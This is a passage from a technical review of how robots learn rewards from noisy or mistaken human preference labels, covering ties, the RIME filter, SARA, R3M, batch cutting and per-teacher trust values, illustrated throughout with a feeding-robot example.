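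This result is encouraging, but the researchers did the labelling themselves. Their written instructions ranked stability first, then speed, then posture. Mu and colleagues don't describe any step to hide from the labellers which method had picked each pair. The test shows that clearer pairs help people who know the task and share the designer's criterion. A diner may have trouble with different pairs than the researchers did, and a map trained on one diner's answers may not suit another.

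### Whether to keep the ties

CLARIFY uses ties to arrange its map but not to learn the reward. LiRE, one of the methods it outperformed, normally labels ties as 0.5, but Mu and colleagues excluded ties from reward learning for every method in their experiments. CLARIFY's better results are therefore not evidence that discarding ties works better than using them.

By contrast, *A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) argues that a model without ties ignores some of the information in "no preference" answers. The simulations by Bıyık and colleagues support this, as do *B-Pref*'s good results with the teacher that gives ties.

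Part of the disagreement comes from how close two clips must be for each simulated teacher to treat them as equal. *B-Pref*'s teacher calls a tie only when the clips' rewards differ by less than a tenth of what an average clip earns, so treating them as equal introduces only a small error. CLARIFY's teacher gives no preference for differences up to five or seven times as large. Teaching the model that such clips are equal could erase a difference worth learning, so discarding these answers makes more sense. Liu and colleagues did find that MTPL's advantage grew as they widened the threshold in one task, but the original method also had fewer choices to learn from as ties became more common.

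With people, the reason for the tie matters as much as its width.

| Meaning of the answer | Example with a feeding robot | Implication for the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Both spoons arrive gently and deliver the food | No difference, both high |
| Equally bad | Both spoons spill soup | No difference, both low |
| Cannot tell | The video doesn't show how hard the spoon presses | Difference unknown |
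| Do not care | One spoon comes from the left, the other from the right | No difference for this person |

The tie losses described here don't distinguish between the first two answers, because these losses depend only on the difference between the clips. This is harmless if other comparisons connect the bad clips to better ones. Otherwise, the robot may learn that two failures are equal without learning that they are failures. A separate "both bad" answer would supply that information.

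The case for keeping a tie is strongest when "equally good" means "do not care." The diner has noticed that the spoon can come from either side and doesn't mind which, so the robot can choose the side that is safer or easier to reach. This answer applies only to that diner, since someone with poor sight in one eye may have a strong preference.

The case for discarding an "equally good" answer is strongest when the person meant "cannot tell." Rao and Kupper's threshold allows for a judge who misses small differences, but a tie is still most likely when the two rewards are equal. A tie therefore pulls the model's estimates of the two rewards together, even if the judge missed a large difference.

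None of these three robot-learning studies used people's answers to test whether keeping ties works better than discarding them. Until one does, the simplest safeguard is to let people say why they chose a tie. Christiano and colleagues partly did this by offering a separate "impossible to compare" answer, which works when people know they have missed something. But a person who never suspects that the spoon is pressing too hard will call the two clips equally good, and the program will have no sign that the answer is unreliable.

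## RIME: finding and correcting wrong labels

People often don't know when they have given a wrong answer, but a program can look for answers that don't fit the others. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this with a filter that compares each label with the reward model's prediction, then keeps, discards or reverses the label. RIME outperformed the leading methods of 2024 when errors were random. It is less reliable when errors depend on what the clips show, because the reward model can learn those errors and the filter may then remove correct answers.

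### How the filter treats a label

RIME adds its filter to PEBBLE. When the teacher chooses a clip, the filter computes the mismatch

$$d=-\ln P(\text{chosen clip}),$$

where $P$ is the reward model's probability for that choice. This is the same surprise that the cross-entropy loss adds up. If $d$ is below a lower threshold, the label trains the model as usual. If $d$ is above an upper threshold, the program reverses the label before using it. Anything in between stays out of the current update. The program keeps every answer on file and sorts them all again at each update, so a label it leaves out now may count later.

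The upper threshold is fixed at 3 ln 10, or about 6.9. A label exceeds it when the model assigns the chosen clip a probability of less than one in a thousand. A small difference in scores is enough to reach this threshold, because the model scores each step between −1 and 1 and a clip has 50 steps, so the two clips need to differ by an average of only 0.14 per step.

The lower threshold moves during training:

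$$\tau_{\text{lower}}=-\ln\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}\rho+w_t\,s.$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest mismatch among the labels used in the last update, $s$ is the standard deviation of the mismatches, and $w_t$ is a weight that falls over time. The first two terms come from a proof. If no correct label has a mismatch above $\rho$, the model gives every correct label a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. A wrong label then gets at most $1-e^{-\rho}$, so its mismatch is at least $-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})$, which is close to $-\ln\rho+\rho/2$ when $\rho$ is small. With $\rho=0.1$, correct labels have mismatches of at most 0.1 and wrong labels have mismatches of at least 2.35. The two ranges meet when $\rho$ is about 0.69 and overlap above that.

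The proof requires the largest mismatch among correct labels, but those labels can't be identified with certainty. The program instead uses the largest mismatch among the labels it has kept or reversed, so the guarantee depends on whether it sorted those labels correctly.

The last term makes the filter more tolerant at the start, when the robot keeps producing unfamiliar behaviour and even correct labels can have a large mismatch. Its weight falls from 3 to 1 over the first 60 rounds of reward training in the walking tasks and the first 600 in the arm tasks.

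Suppose a diner prefers clip A, where the spoon rests on the lip, to clip B, where the spoon presses against it, but hits the key for B. For simplicity, let $\rho$ stay at 0.5 and $s$ at 0.3.

| Point in training | Lower threshold | Model's chance of B | Mismatch | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Early, weight 3 | 1.84 | 0.20 | 1.61 | Kept as B |
| Later, weight 1 | 1.24 | 0.20 | 1.61 | Left out |
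| Late, weight 1 | 1.24 | 0.0005 | 7.60 | Reversed to A |

Early on, the wrong label exerts a pull of 0.8 on the fitted difference towards B. Leaving the label out removes that pull. Reversing it adds almost nothing at first, a pull of 0.0005 towards A, because the model already predicts A with near certainty. However, Cheng and colleagues found that reversing labels raised success from 51% to 80% in a task where a robot arm presses a button and 30% of the labels are wrong. But this comparison used five runs with standard deviations of nearly 30 points, so luck could explain much of the gain.

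The rule cannot correct a tie, because a reversed tie is still a tie. The ties that conflict most with the model's prediction therefore go back into training unchanged.

### The warm start

A filter that relies on the model's predictions needs reasonable predictions from the beginning. If it removes good labels early, the model gets worse and the filter makes more mistakes.

PEBBLE begins with an exploration phase that rewards the robot for reaching unfamiliar states. It then keeps the policy but resets the value network, which estimates how much reward will follow each action, and starts with an untrained reward model. Cheng and colleagues found that walking robots lost much of their early progress during this transition when 30% of the labels were wrong. To address this, they train the reward model during exploration to predict the exploration reward. The program then keeps the policy,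 value network and reward model, since all three are consistent with one another.

Filtering labels can give worse results than leaving the wrong ones in. In the two-legged Walker task with 10% wrong labels, PEBBLE had an average return of 749. Adding the filter without the warm start lowered this to 688, while adding it with the warm start raised it to 909.

By then, however, the model has learned to reward novelty, not what anyone prefers. Novelty is a sensible first guess for a robot learning to walk, since walking takes it to new states, but it may be a bad one for a feeding robot, because a nervous diner may want the spoon to hold still.

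### Results with random errors

Cheng and colleagues used *B-Pref*'s Mistake teacher at five error rates up to 30%, with ten runs for each. The table averages the results over all five rates. It gives true return for the first three tasks and the percentage of successful attempts for the others.

| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---:|---:|
| Walker (two legs) | 692 | 838 |
| Cheetah (running) | 605 | 602 |
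| Quadruped (four legs) | 209 | 416 |
| Pressing a button | 50 | 86 |
| Sweeping a ball into a hole | 19 | 52 |
| Hammering | 26 | 42 |

RIME did better than PEBBLE in every task except Cheetah, where the two were level. SURF, which labels extra pairs with its own predictions, did worse than PEBBLE in all six tasks, as did RUNE and MRN. These three methods were designed to learn more from fewer answers, which also makes each wrong answer matter more.

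With an oracle teacher, which gives no wrong labels to filter, RIME scored 959 on Walker and PEBBLE scored 877, so some of RIME's advantage comes from something other than handling wrong labels.

The averages also combine runs with different numbers of answers, because Cheng and colleagues doubled the number once the error rate reached 20%. With 500 answers, RIME's return on Walker fell from 909 at 10% errors to 493 at 30%. Doubling the answers at 30% raised it to 741. RIME beat PEBBLE in five of six comparisons where PEBBLE had twice as many answers, so the filter helps roughly as much as doubling the labelling effort.

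Collecting more answers doesn't help much at higher error rates. A majority vote needs four to five times as many answers at 40% errors as at 30% to be equally reliable. But even with ten times as many answers at 40% errors, RIME scored only 555 on Walker, compared with 741 at 30%. This suggests that the method itself partly limits performance, not just the information in the answers.

The test with people was more encouraging. Five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a one-legged simulated robot, knowing only that it should do backflips. Each gave 100 answers for each method, and Cheng and colleagues shuffled the clips from RIME and PEBBLE together so that the students couldn't tell which method had produced each clip. Nearly 40% of the answers contradicted a reward handwritten by experts. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

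By contrast, Cheng and colleagues counted RIME's result on Cheetah as a failure when 40% of the 1,000 answers had random errors. The tasks differ, but the students' mismatches seem unlikely to have been random. The mismatches may have fallen mostly on pairs where the choice made little difference, or the students may have had a different idea of a good backflip.

### Errors that depend on the clips

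Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the number of wrong labels stays the same but different labels are wrong. They made 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of a simulated teacher's answers wrong, choosing which ones based on what the clips showed or what the reward model predicted. They trained RIME five times per condition on the same six tasks. The table shows the average true return at 30% errors, with randomly placed errors for comparison.

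| Where the errors fall | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Button |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 | 2,782 |
| Clips with similar recorded states and actions | 517 | 381 | 214 | 1,306 |
| Clips that a neural network encodes similarly | 663 | 369 | 230 | – |
| Clips that differ in the size of the movements or torques | 625 | 440 | 216 | 3,477 |
| Pairs to which the reward model gives nearly equal totals | 498 | 182 | 195 | 865 |
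| Mixture: similar clips and nearly equal totals | 369 | 295 | 156 | 1,124 |
| Mixture: movement size and nearly equal totals | 338 | 403 | 130 | – |
| Mixture: similar encodings and nearly equal totals | 267 | 433 | 150 | – |
| Pairs where the wrong answer best fits the model | 550 | 408 | 85 | 714 |

Across all four error rates, RIME did worse under other kinds of error than under random errors in 65 of 96 comparisons in the walking and running tasks, and in 49 of 60 in the arm tasks. Errors on pairs with nearly equal predicted totals were among the most harmful, whether alone or mixed with other errors. The last row shows a deliberate attack on the filter, which no real teacher could carry out reliably because it requires knowing both the right answer and the model's prediction.

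These counts overstate the strength of the evidence. All comparisons for one task and error rate use the same five runs with random errors, so one unlucky set affects them all. Li and colleagues also tried several weightings for the mixture with movement size and used what they call the optimum for each case, presumably the most damaging one, but they made no such selection for the random errors.

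Walker looks like the main exception, with six of the eight patterns less harmful than random errors at a 30% error rate, but it is unclear whether RIME copes better with patterned errors there. The result for random errors is surprisingly low, at 363. Cheng and colleagues reported 741 for the same method, task, error rate and number of answers, and all eight patterned results are below 741. Differences in the set-up could account for some of this gap.

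The result for movement size is more convincing, because RIME also did better with these errors than with random ones in the button and sweeping tasks once the error rate reached 20%. Li and colleagues suggest that the pattern makes the errors easy to detect. Another possible reason is that, under their formula, the chance of a reversed answer is high when the clip with the larger movements comes first and low when it comes second. A reward model that scores each clip separately can't learn an effect of order, so if the experiments followed the formula, these errors would have been fairly random from the model's perspective.

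Mislabeling similar clips should do little harm, since their true rewards are usually close. Some of the Walker results fit this, but the arm tasks do not. In the button task, RIME's return fell by more than half. Bakshi and Bose's drawer-opening planner also depended on ranking nearly equal clips correctly, and pressing a button may depend on similarly small differences in position.

### When leaving the labels alone works better

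Li and colleagues also trained PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, which don't filter labels, under every kind of error except the deliberate attack. The counts below are based on their reported returns.

| Task | RIME best of the four | RIME better than PEBBLE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cheetah | 6 of 32 | 13 of 32 |
| Walker | 16 of 32 | 21 of 32 |
| Quadruped | 23 of 32 | 28 of 32 |
| Three arm tasks | 45 of 60 | 51 of 60 |

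The paper's summary states that methods without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings, which is true for Cheetah but not for the results as a whole. The paper reports that RIME was not consistently the best in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, but the figures calculated from final returns are 81%, 50% and 28%. The higher figures may be based on something other than the final return.

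The failures on Cheetah are still serious. With 40% errors on pairs that were both similar and close in predicted total, RIME stopped working completely, with an average return of 0.04, while PEBBLE still worked a little and reached 280.

### Language models as teachers

Researchers increasingly use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, instead of a person to compare examples of the robot's behaviour. Li and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL. The model described two images, then chose the one closer to the goal. If the model was unsure, the program discarded the pair.

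In a task where a cart balances a pole, the smallest model got 45.8% of its answers wrong. The policy trained on those answers still had a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random (values nearer zero are better). Most of the model's mistakes involved poles at almost the same angle, so the learned reward still separated upright poles from falling ones.

A language model's errors may not always be harmless. The larger models made far fewer mistakes on the pole, 7.0% and 0.8%, but their policies did worse than policies trained with the same number of random errors. Each comparison used only one run, so this is weak evidence.

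In a harder task, where an arm pushes a football into a goal, the three models answered wrongly 46%, 36% and 30% of the time, and none of the policies solved the task. In one pair, the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view. Someone watching a feeding robot on video could overlook a pressing spoon in the same way. Asking more questions from the same camera angle wouldn't correct that error.

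Qwen 2.5 VL dates from early 2025, and newer models may misread fewer images. The remaining errors could still be unsafe to learn from, because their effect depends heavily on which pairs the teacher gets wrong, as the pole and football examples show.

### How a filter can strengthen an error

Suppose ten people compare clips like A, in which the spoon moves gently, and B, in which it moves briskly but presses on the lip. The pressure is hard to see, so eight of them choose B. Without a filter, the reward model that best fits these labels gives B a 0.8 probability of being preferred and a reward ln 4, or about 1.4 points, higher than A's.

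With a lower threshold of 1.24, as in the earlier example, the filter removes the two correct answers because their mismatch of 1.61 is above the threshold. Only answers for B remain, so the fitted lead keeps growing. Once the lead passes 6.9, the program reverses the two correct answers, and all ten then favour B, the spoon that hurts.

If eight of the ten had been right, the same steps would have removed two real mistakes. The filter makes all the labels match the majority, whether the majority is right or wrong. Random errors at a rate below one half leave the right answer in the majority for every kind of pair, which is why RIME works well against them. Errors that depend on the clips can put the wrong answer in the majority for some pairs, even if the overall error rate is only 10%.

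The filter also has difficulty with pairs that the model can't yet rank. When the two predicted totals are equal, either answer has a mismatch of 0.69. In runs with 30% random errors, Cheng and colleagues found that the lower threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 in the button task. Both are above 0.69, so a wrong answer about such a pair passes the filter and influences the model's later predictions. This is probably why errors on pairs with nearly equal totals did so much damage.

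At a threshold of 0.71, the program keeps an answer only if the model predicted at least a 49% chance of that choice, so it leaves out nearly every answer that disagrees with the model. When people are truly split seven to three between two clips, the Bradley–Terry model would fit a mild preference to all their answers, but this filtering turns it into a very strong one.

The same thing can happen to one person's less common wishes. A diner may usually like the spoon to move quickly but want it to move slowly for soup. If soup appears in one query out of ten and the model has learned only that faster is better, it may assign a probability of 0.1 to the diner preferring the slow spoon for soup. The mismatch is 2.3, so the filter leaves the answer out, and the model isn't trained on the evidence that soup is different. If the model becomes confident enough, the filter will reverse the answer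 and record that this diner likes fast soup. Repeating the question would help distinguish an unusual wish from a mistake, but RIME doesn't do this.

If the designer knows where errors are likely, the program can select labels by content instead of by agreement with the model. Li and colleagues tried this on Walker with errors in the labels for similar clips. They left out the most similar pairs, up to the known share of errors, and got consistently better results than with RIME alone. This approach is demanding because someone has to know both the kind of mistake and how common it is.

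### Scoring behaviour by resemblance

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* introduces SARA, a method that avoids deciding which labels are wrong. It puts the chosen clip from each pair in one set and the rejected clip in another. If the answer was a tie, it puts both clips in both sets.

A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers. A second network combines the lists from a random half of a pile into one. Training brings the combined lists for the two halves of the chosen pile closer together, does the same for the rejected pile, and pushes the two piles' lists apart. The halves change every round, so the networks have to learn what the chosen clips have in common instead of memorising particular pairs. After training, the program combines the entire chosen pile into one reference. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity, from −1 to 1, between that reference and the robot's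 behaviour so far.

A wrong label puts the worse clip of a pair in the chosen pile and the better one in the rejected pile. In the ordinary fit, such a label affects the model most when the model is most confident of the opposite. In SARA, each misplaced clip is one among hundreds and probably has little in common with the others in its pile. If 20% of the labels are wrong, 80% of the clips in the chosen pile are still the better of their pair, compared with 20% in the rejected pile.

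The tests used 100 to 500 pairs per task from fixed recordings, labelled by people. The researchers then reversed a further 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the choices at random and trained each method eight times. They used three baselines. The first was the Preference Transformer, which fits a Bradley–Terry reward. The second was the same model with a filter that drops the labels with the highest loss, up to 30% of the total. The third was DPPO, which learns a policy without a reward model.

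On recordings of a hopping robot, SARA's normalised score was 85 with no added errors and 83 with 20% added errors. The Preference Transformer fell from 74 to 50, and the filtered version from 80 to 63. Across six tasks and four error rates, SARA beat the Preference Transformer in 16 of 24 cases and each of the other two methods in 18. The paper reports p < 0.01 for all three comparisons, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests because the test counts results at four error rates on the same task as independent.

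SARA's robustness came with a lower score when the labels were good. On another set of hopping recordings with no added errors, it scored 80, while DPPO scored 108.

Policy scores are also a doubtful measure here, because learning from fixed recordings can succeed with a bad reward. In one walking task with 40% added errors, the Preference Transformer's learned reward had a correlation of −0.14 with the true reward, yet its policy scored 94, against 108 for a policy trained on the true reward. The correlations are better evidence for SARA. In the same task, the correlation between SARA's reward and the true one fell from 0.84 without added errors to 0.51 at 40%, a clear loss that still leaves the reward usable.

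No experiment has yet compared SARA with RIME. RIME needs new answers during training, whereas SARA was tested on a fixed set. The added errors were also all random. If most people choose the brisk spoon because they can't see the pressure, the chosen pile will be mostly spoons that press, and SARA will reward more of them. A single reference may also obscure a diner's less common wishes. If the chosen pile has nine brisk spoonfuls for every slow spoonful of soup, a brisk spoonful of soup could score higher than the slow one the diner asked for.

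## Limiting the influence of wrong labels

RIME must identify wrong labels before it can remove or reverse them. A program can avoid this step by limiting how much any wrong label can change the learned reward. It can set the limit for each answer, each batch of answers or each person who answers. Each of these limits depends on a different assumption about how people make mistakes.

### Each answer

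When a diner hits the wrong key, the ordinary fit has to bend the reward to account for the answer. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give the program another way to account for it. Their method, R3M, adds a correction δ to each answer and minimises

$$L=\sum_i\big[-\ln P_i+\lambda|\delta_i|\big],\qquad P_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta_i+\delta_i)}}.$$

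Here $\Delta_i$ is the reward model's total for the chosen clip minus its total for the rejected one, and $P_i$ is the modelled probability of the recorded choice. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, is the penalty for each unit of correction. Without a penalty, the program could account for every answer with corrections and learn nothing about the reward. Because the penalty is the same for every unit, a correction stays at exactly zero unless it would reduce the loss by more than the penalty it adds.

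The program alternates between the corrections and the reward. When an answer comes up in training, the program first holds the reward model still and computes the best correction, which has a simple formula:

$$\delta_i=\max\big(0,\ \ln(1/\lambda-1)-\Delta_i\big).$$

The program then keeps the correction fixed while it makes a small update to the reward model. The next time the same answer comes up, it computes a new correction from the improved reward model. This adds almost no computation to training.

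When λ is 0.5, the logarithm is zero, so an answer gets no correction if the model already rates the chosen clip higher. If the model rates the chosen clip three points lower, the correction is 3, which raises the probability of the answer from 0.05 to 0.5 and reduces the answer's pull on the fitted difference from 0.95 to 0.5. For any λ, a correction raises the probability to exactly 1 − λ, so no single answer's pull can exceed λ.

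The table shows what this cap does to the fitted difference when ten people compare the same two clips.

| Split of the answers | Ordinary fit | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nine to one | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Seven to three | 0.85 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Five to five | 0 | 0 | anything from −2.2 to 2.2 |

If the dissenting answers are mistakes, the larger reward differences are closer to the truth. If people really are divided, the cap turns a mild preference into a strong one, as RIME's filter does, though the difference stays finite. The last cell shows a subtler problem. With a penalty of 0.1, the model can give two equally good clips quite different rewards without increasing the loss, which could mislead a planner like Bakshi and Bose's.

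A low penalty λ also makes corrections common. At the start of training, when all clips have similar total rewards, any λ below 0.5 results in a correction to every answer, right or wrong.

#### What the theorem guarantees

Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound for a simplified problem with a single decision and a finite table of situations and actions. With high probability, the mean squared error of the learned reward differences is at most

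$$\frac{4}{c^2}\left(\frac{4s}{n}+\frac{C\,m}{n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $s$ the number of corrupted ones, $m$ the number of entries in the table, and $c$ and $C$ are constants. The error vanishes as answers accumulate, provided that the corrupted ones grow more slowly than the total. As long as $s$ is no larger than $m$, the error shrinks at the same rate as it would with clean labels. With 100 table entries and 10,000 answers, this allows about 100 corrupted answers, or 1%.

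People err more often than that, and the bound guarantees little when they err at a steady rate. The constant $c$ is at most 1/4, so with 10% of answers corrupted the bound is at least 25.6. That allows a typical error of five points, which is the difference between even odds and 99% certainty.

The theorem also has a limitation that matters more for R3M, which is that it sets the penalty for a correction at 1 in the notation used here. At that value, the formula for the correction contains the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, so every correction is zero and R3M becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with a limit on the size of the rewards. The theorem therefore shows that a small number of wrong labels does little lasting harm to an ordinary fit, but not that corrections improve the fit or find the wrong labels. The robot experiments used penalties between 0.1 and 0.9, which the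 theorem as stated doesn't cover.

#### The robot experiments

The case for R3M thus depends on its tests. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots with three kinds of teacher that make mistakes, running each condition ten times. Two of the teachers resemble *B-Pref*'s Stoc and Myopic teachers. The third reverses its labels on the clearest pairs in each group of 64, which are the mistakes a person is least likely to make. The table shows its results as a fraction of the return achieved with the true reward, listing the ordinary fit first and R3M second.

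| Pairs reversed | Cheetah | Ant (four legs) | Hopper (one leg) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 of 64 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| 8 of 64 | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 16 of 64 | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R3M did better in eight of the nine comparisons, but once a quarter of the pairs were mislabeled, neither method produced a useful robot. R3M's gains were larger when errors fell mostly on close pairs. With a rationality constant of 0.5, it raised Ant's score from 0.67 to 0.85 and Hopper's from 0.41 to 0.65. Wrong labels were much more common among the answers that received corrections than among the rest.

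Some of this advantage may come from tuning. Bukharin and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best true return, and R3M has one more setting than the ordinary fit. For Cheetah and Ant, they chose from 81 combinations with R3M and nine without it. Results varied a lot between runs, so the best of 81 will tend to look better than the best of nine even if the extra setting does nothing. The paper does report that values of the extra setting close to the chosen ones also beat the ordinary fit. But the chosen values cover the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, with no obvious pattern to guide the choice for a new task.

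The length of the clips is another reason for caution. For two of the three teachers, each clip was a single time step, which a program can compare with another by reward but which would give a person almost nothing to judge.

Bukharin and colleagues used human answers only in their text experiments, where a language model learned from people's comparisons of chatbot replies and of summaries. Their method applied corrections to about 1.2% of the comparisons of replies and 10.8% of those of summaries. These shares depend on how heavily the method penalizes corrections, so they aren't measured error rates. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's 64% of the time with corrections and 60% without. For summaries, the figures were 62% and 58%.

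### Each batch

A single wrong label can do more damage when a program keeps a set of candidate rewards and discards every candidate that conflicts with an answer. One wrong answer from the diner would remove the reward that describes what she wants, and no later answer could restore it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* by collecting answers in batches and tolerating some conflicts in each.

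A candidate agrees with an answer if it gives the chosen clip at least as high a total as the rejected one. With $N$ answers in a batch and an assumed error rate $\gamma$, a candidate survives if it agrees with at least $(1-\gamma)N$ of them, rounded down. Suppose the diner answers ten questions and makes two mistakes. With an assumed error rate of 20%, a candidate must agree with at least eight of the ten answers to survive.

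| Candidate reward | Agrees with | No errors allowed | Two errors allowed |
|---|---:|---|---|
| What the diner wants | 8 | Discarded | Kept |
| The same, but ignoring pressure on the lip | 9 | Discarded | Kept |
| One that fits every answer, slips included | 10 | Kept | Kept |
| Speed alone | 6 | Discarded | Discarded |

A strict rule would keep only the candidate that matches all ten answers, including the diner's mistakes. The tolerant rule also keeps that candidate, but treats it no better than one that matches eight. The next ten answers will probably rule it out, because a candidate has to pass every batch and the diner's next mistakes will be on different questions.

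The program can't list every possible neural network, so it works with 16 candidates at a time. It replaces the exact count of agreements with a smooth approximation and adjusts the networks until they pass all the batches so far. It then removes any that still fail the exact rule and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the others. To make each batch useful, it asks about a pair only if at least five of the 16 networks disagree with the rest. The robot acts on the average of the 16 rewards.

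Xie and colleagues prove that the true reward always stays in the set of candidates if no batch contains more errors than the rule allows, but they don't prove that the false ones are removed. Their limit on the number of questions needed applies only when every answer is correct. If a diner fails to notice pressure on the lip in two answers of every batch, a candidate that makes the same two mistakes agrees with all ten answers each time and is never removed.

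#### Guessing the error rate

If the assumed error rate is too low, wrong labels can again remove the true reward for good, as when a batch has three errors but the method allows only two. This can happen even when the assumed rate is right on average. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.2, independently of the others, a batch of ten has more than two errors 32% of the time. The true reward would then have about a 2% chance of remaining after ten batches, and the experiments used at least 30.

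Allowing more errors makes the rule less likely to reject the true reward but more likely to accept false ones. A candidate that matches the answers only by chance passes 5% of batches when the rule allows two errors in ten, 17% when it allows three and 62% when it allows five. To give the true reward a 90% chance of surviving 100 batches, the rule would have to allow six errors in ten, and a candidate that guesses would then pass 83% of batches.

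Larger batches would ease this conflict because the proportion of errors is more predictable. With 100 answers and 35 errors allowed, a diner who errs 20% of the time would almost never exceed the limit, while a candidate no better than chance would pass in fewer than one in 500 batches.

Xie and colleagues varied the assumed error rate for a simulated walking robot when 20% of the labels were wrong. Performance dropped significantly when they assumed no errors, but assuming 30% had little effect. They also found that batches of 5, 10, 15 and 20 answers worked about equally well. But their program reversed randomly chosen labels in each batch, apparently always the same share, so no batch had unusually many errors. A real diner would make more errors on a tiring day, so some batches would contain more than others.

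That fixed share also affects the main results, where the assumed rate equaled the true one. The table shows true returns averaged over five runs.

| Task | True reward | Ordinary fit, no errors | Ordinary fit, 30% errors | Batch cutting, no errors | Batch cutting, 30% errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Swinging up a pole | 149 | 143 | 43 | 138 | 111 |
| Walking on two legs | 473 | 444 | 277 | 459 | 417 |
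| Humanoid standing up | 210 | 107 | 69 | 135 | 107 |

The robots used a planner instead of a trained policy. The ordinary fit did much worse, but it averaged three networks instead of 16, which could explain part of the gap. Xie and colleagues didn't compare their method with RIME, R3M or any other method designed for wrong labels.

Wrong labels hurt the method more in a harder task, where a four-legged robot had to stand on its hind legs. They lowered the method's score from −44 to −76 and the ordinary fit's score from −62 to −101. The score with the true reward was −31.

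### Each person

Neither R3M nor batch cutting uses the name of the person who answered, though it can be very informative. If one carer has confused the two keys, every one of her answers is wrong, and a program that knew this could reverse them all. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each person $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and model that person's answers as

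$$P_k(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B))}}.$$

Each person's trust value works like the rationality constant β, except that it can be negative. A positive value makes the program follow the person's answers, a value near zero makes it ignore them, and a negative value makes it reverse them. The program learns the trust values and the reward together. A person's trust value rises if the person tends to choose the clip with the higher estimated reward and falls if they tend to choose the other one.

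More answers can't determine the signs of trust and the reward difference, because the formula contains only their product, and changing both signs leaves every probability the same. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl prefer a gentle spoon to one that presses, and Dana has confused the keys. The formula gives the same probabilities if Dana prefers the spoon that presses and the other three have confused the keys.

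| | Correct reading | Reversed reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reward for gentle minus reward for pressing | +2 | −2 |
| Trust in Ana, Ben and Carl | +1 | −1 |
| Trust in Dana | −1 | +1 |
| Chance that Ana picks the gentle spoon | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Chance that Dana picks the gentle spoon | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Both readings predict the answers equally well, but a robot trained on the second one will press. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting training with the same reward for every clip and the same positive trust for every person. The first update is therefore an ordinary fit to everyone's answers, and because three of the four votes favour the gentle spoon, the reward shifts towards it. From then on, Dana's answers conflict with the reward, and the trust assigned to her falls below zero.

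They tested this with artificial data and counted a run as correct if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true reward. The table shows the share of correct runs out of 200.

| Four simulated teachers | Large random starting rewards | Equal starting rewards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three reliable, one answering at random | 18% | 100% |
| Three reliable, one reversed | 36% | 100% |
| One reliable, three reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

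The last row shows that the method follows the majority, so if most people are wrong in the same way, it learns the reversed reward every time. In a larger test with ten teachers, it was correct in about 99% of runs when reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones and near chance when the numbers were equal. The random starting rewards in the table were unusually large. With starting rewards typical of a neural network, the method still succeeded at least 92% of the time when most teachers were reliable.

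#### Tests on robot tasks

Hosseini and colleagues then added trust values to PEBBLE and trained simulated robots with four teachers, one of whom gave reversed answers. Each query went to only one teacher. In the task of sweeping an object into a hole, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time. With RIME it succeeded about half as often, and with PEBBLE alone its success rate stayed near zero. Training on the true reward gave 100%. On Cheetah, the method with trust values earned a return of about 800, while the best method without them earned 570. The differences were smaller when the fourth teacher answered at random instead of in reverse.

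Hosseini and colleagues say that a reversed teacher is outside what RIME was designed for. But if the program assigns queries at random, one reversed teacher in four looks the same as a 25% chance of reversal on every answer, the kind of error RIME was built to handle. The trust method's advantage comes from tracking who gave each answer. Without that record, a 25% chance of reversal cuts the most an answer can convey from one bit to 0.19 bits. With it, the program can recover the full bit, because a teacher who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right.

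A test using 500 answers to train a walking robot supports this. With two reliable teachers and three who answered at random, the return was 263. Replacing one of the random teachers with one who gave reversed answers raised it to 533. The same kind of replacement helped in three of the four mixtures tested, though each result comes from only five runs.

All the teachers in these experiments were simulated, and the main tests used teachers that reversed every answer. When Hosseini and colleagues made a teacher reverse only some of its answers at random, the trust value the method learned for that teacher settled near zero or slightly above. The method can therefore correct the answers of someone who has swapped the keys, but it can only give less weight to someone who is sometimes careless. A single number per person also can't describe a carer who judges spills well and pressure badly.

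The proof that the answers determine the reward, up to its sign and a harmless constant, assumes that people judge some of the same pairs. In the robot tasks, no two teachers judged the same pair, so the reward network had to generalize from one teacher's clips to another's.

### Error or a different wish

Dana may not have confused the keys. If all the comparisons are about how fast the spoon should move, she may be the only one of the four who likes it slow. The trust method would then give her a negative value and treat each request for a slow spoon as evidence for a fast one, which is worse than ignoring her. R3M and batch cutting wouldn't reverse her answers, but they also assume that one correct reward underlies everyone's choices.

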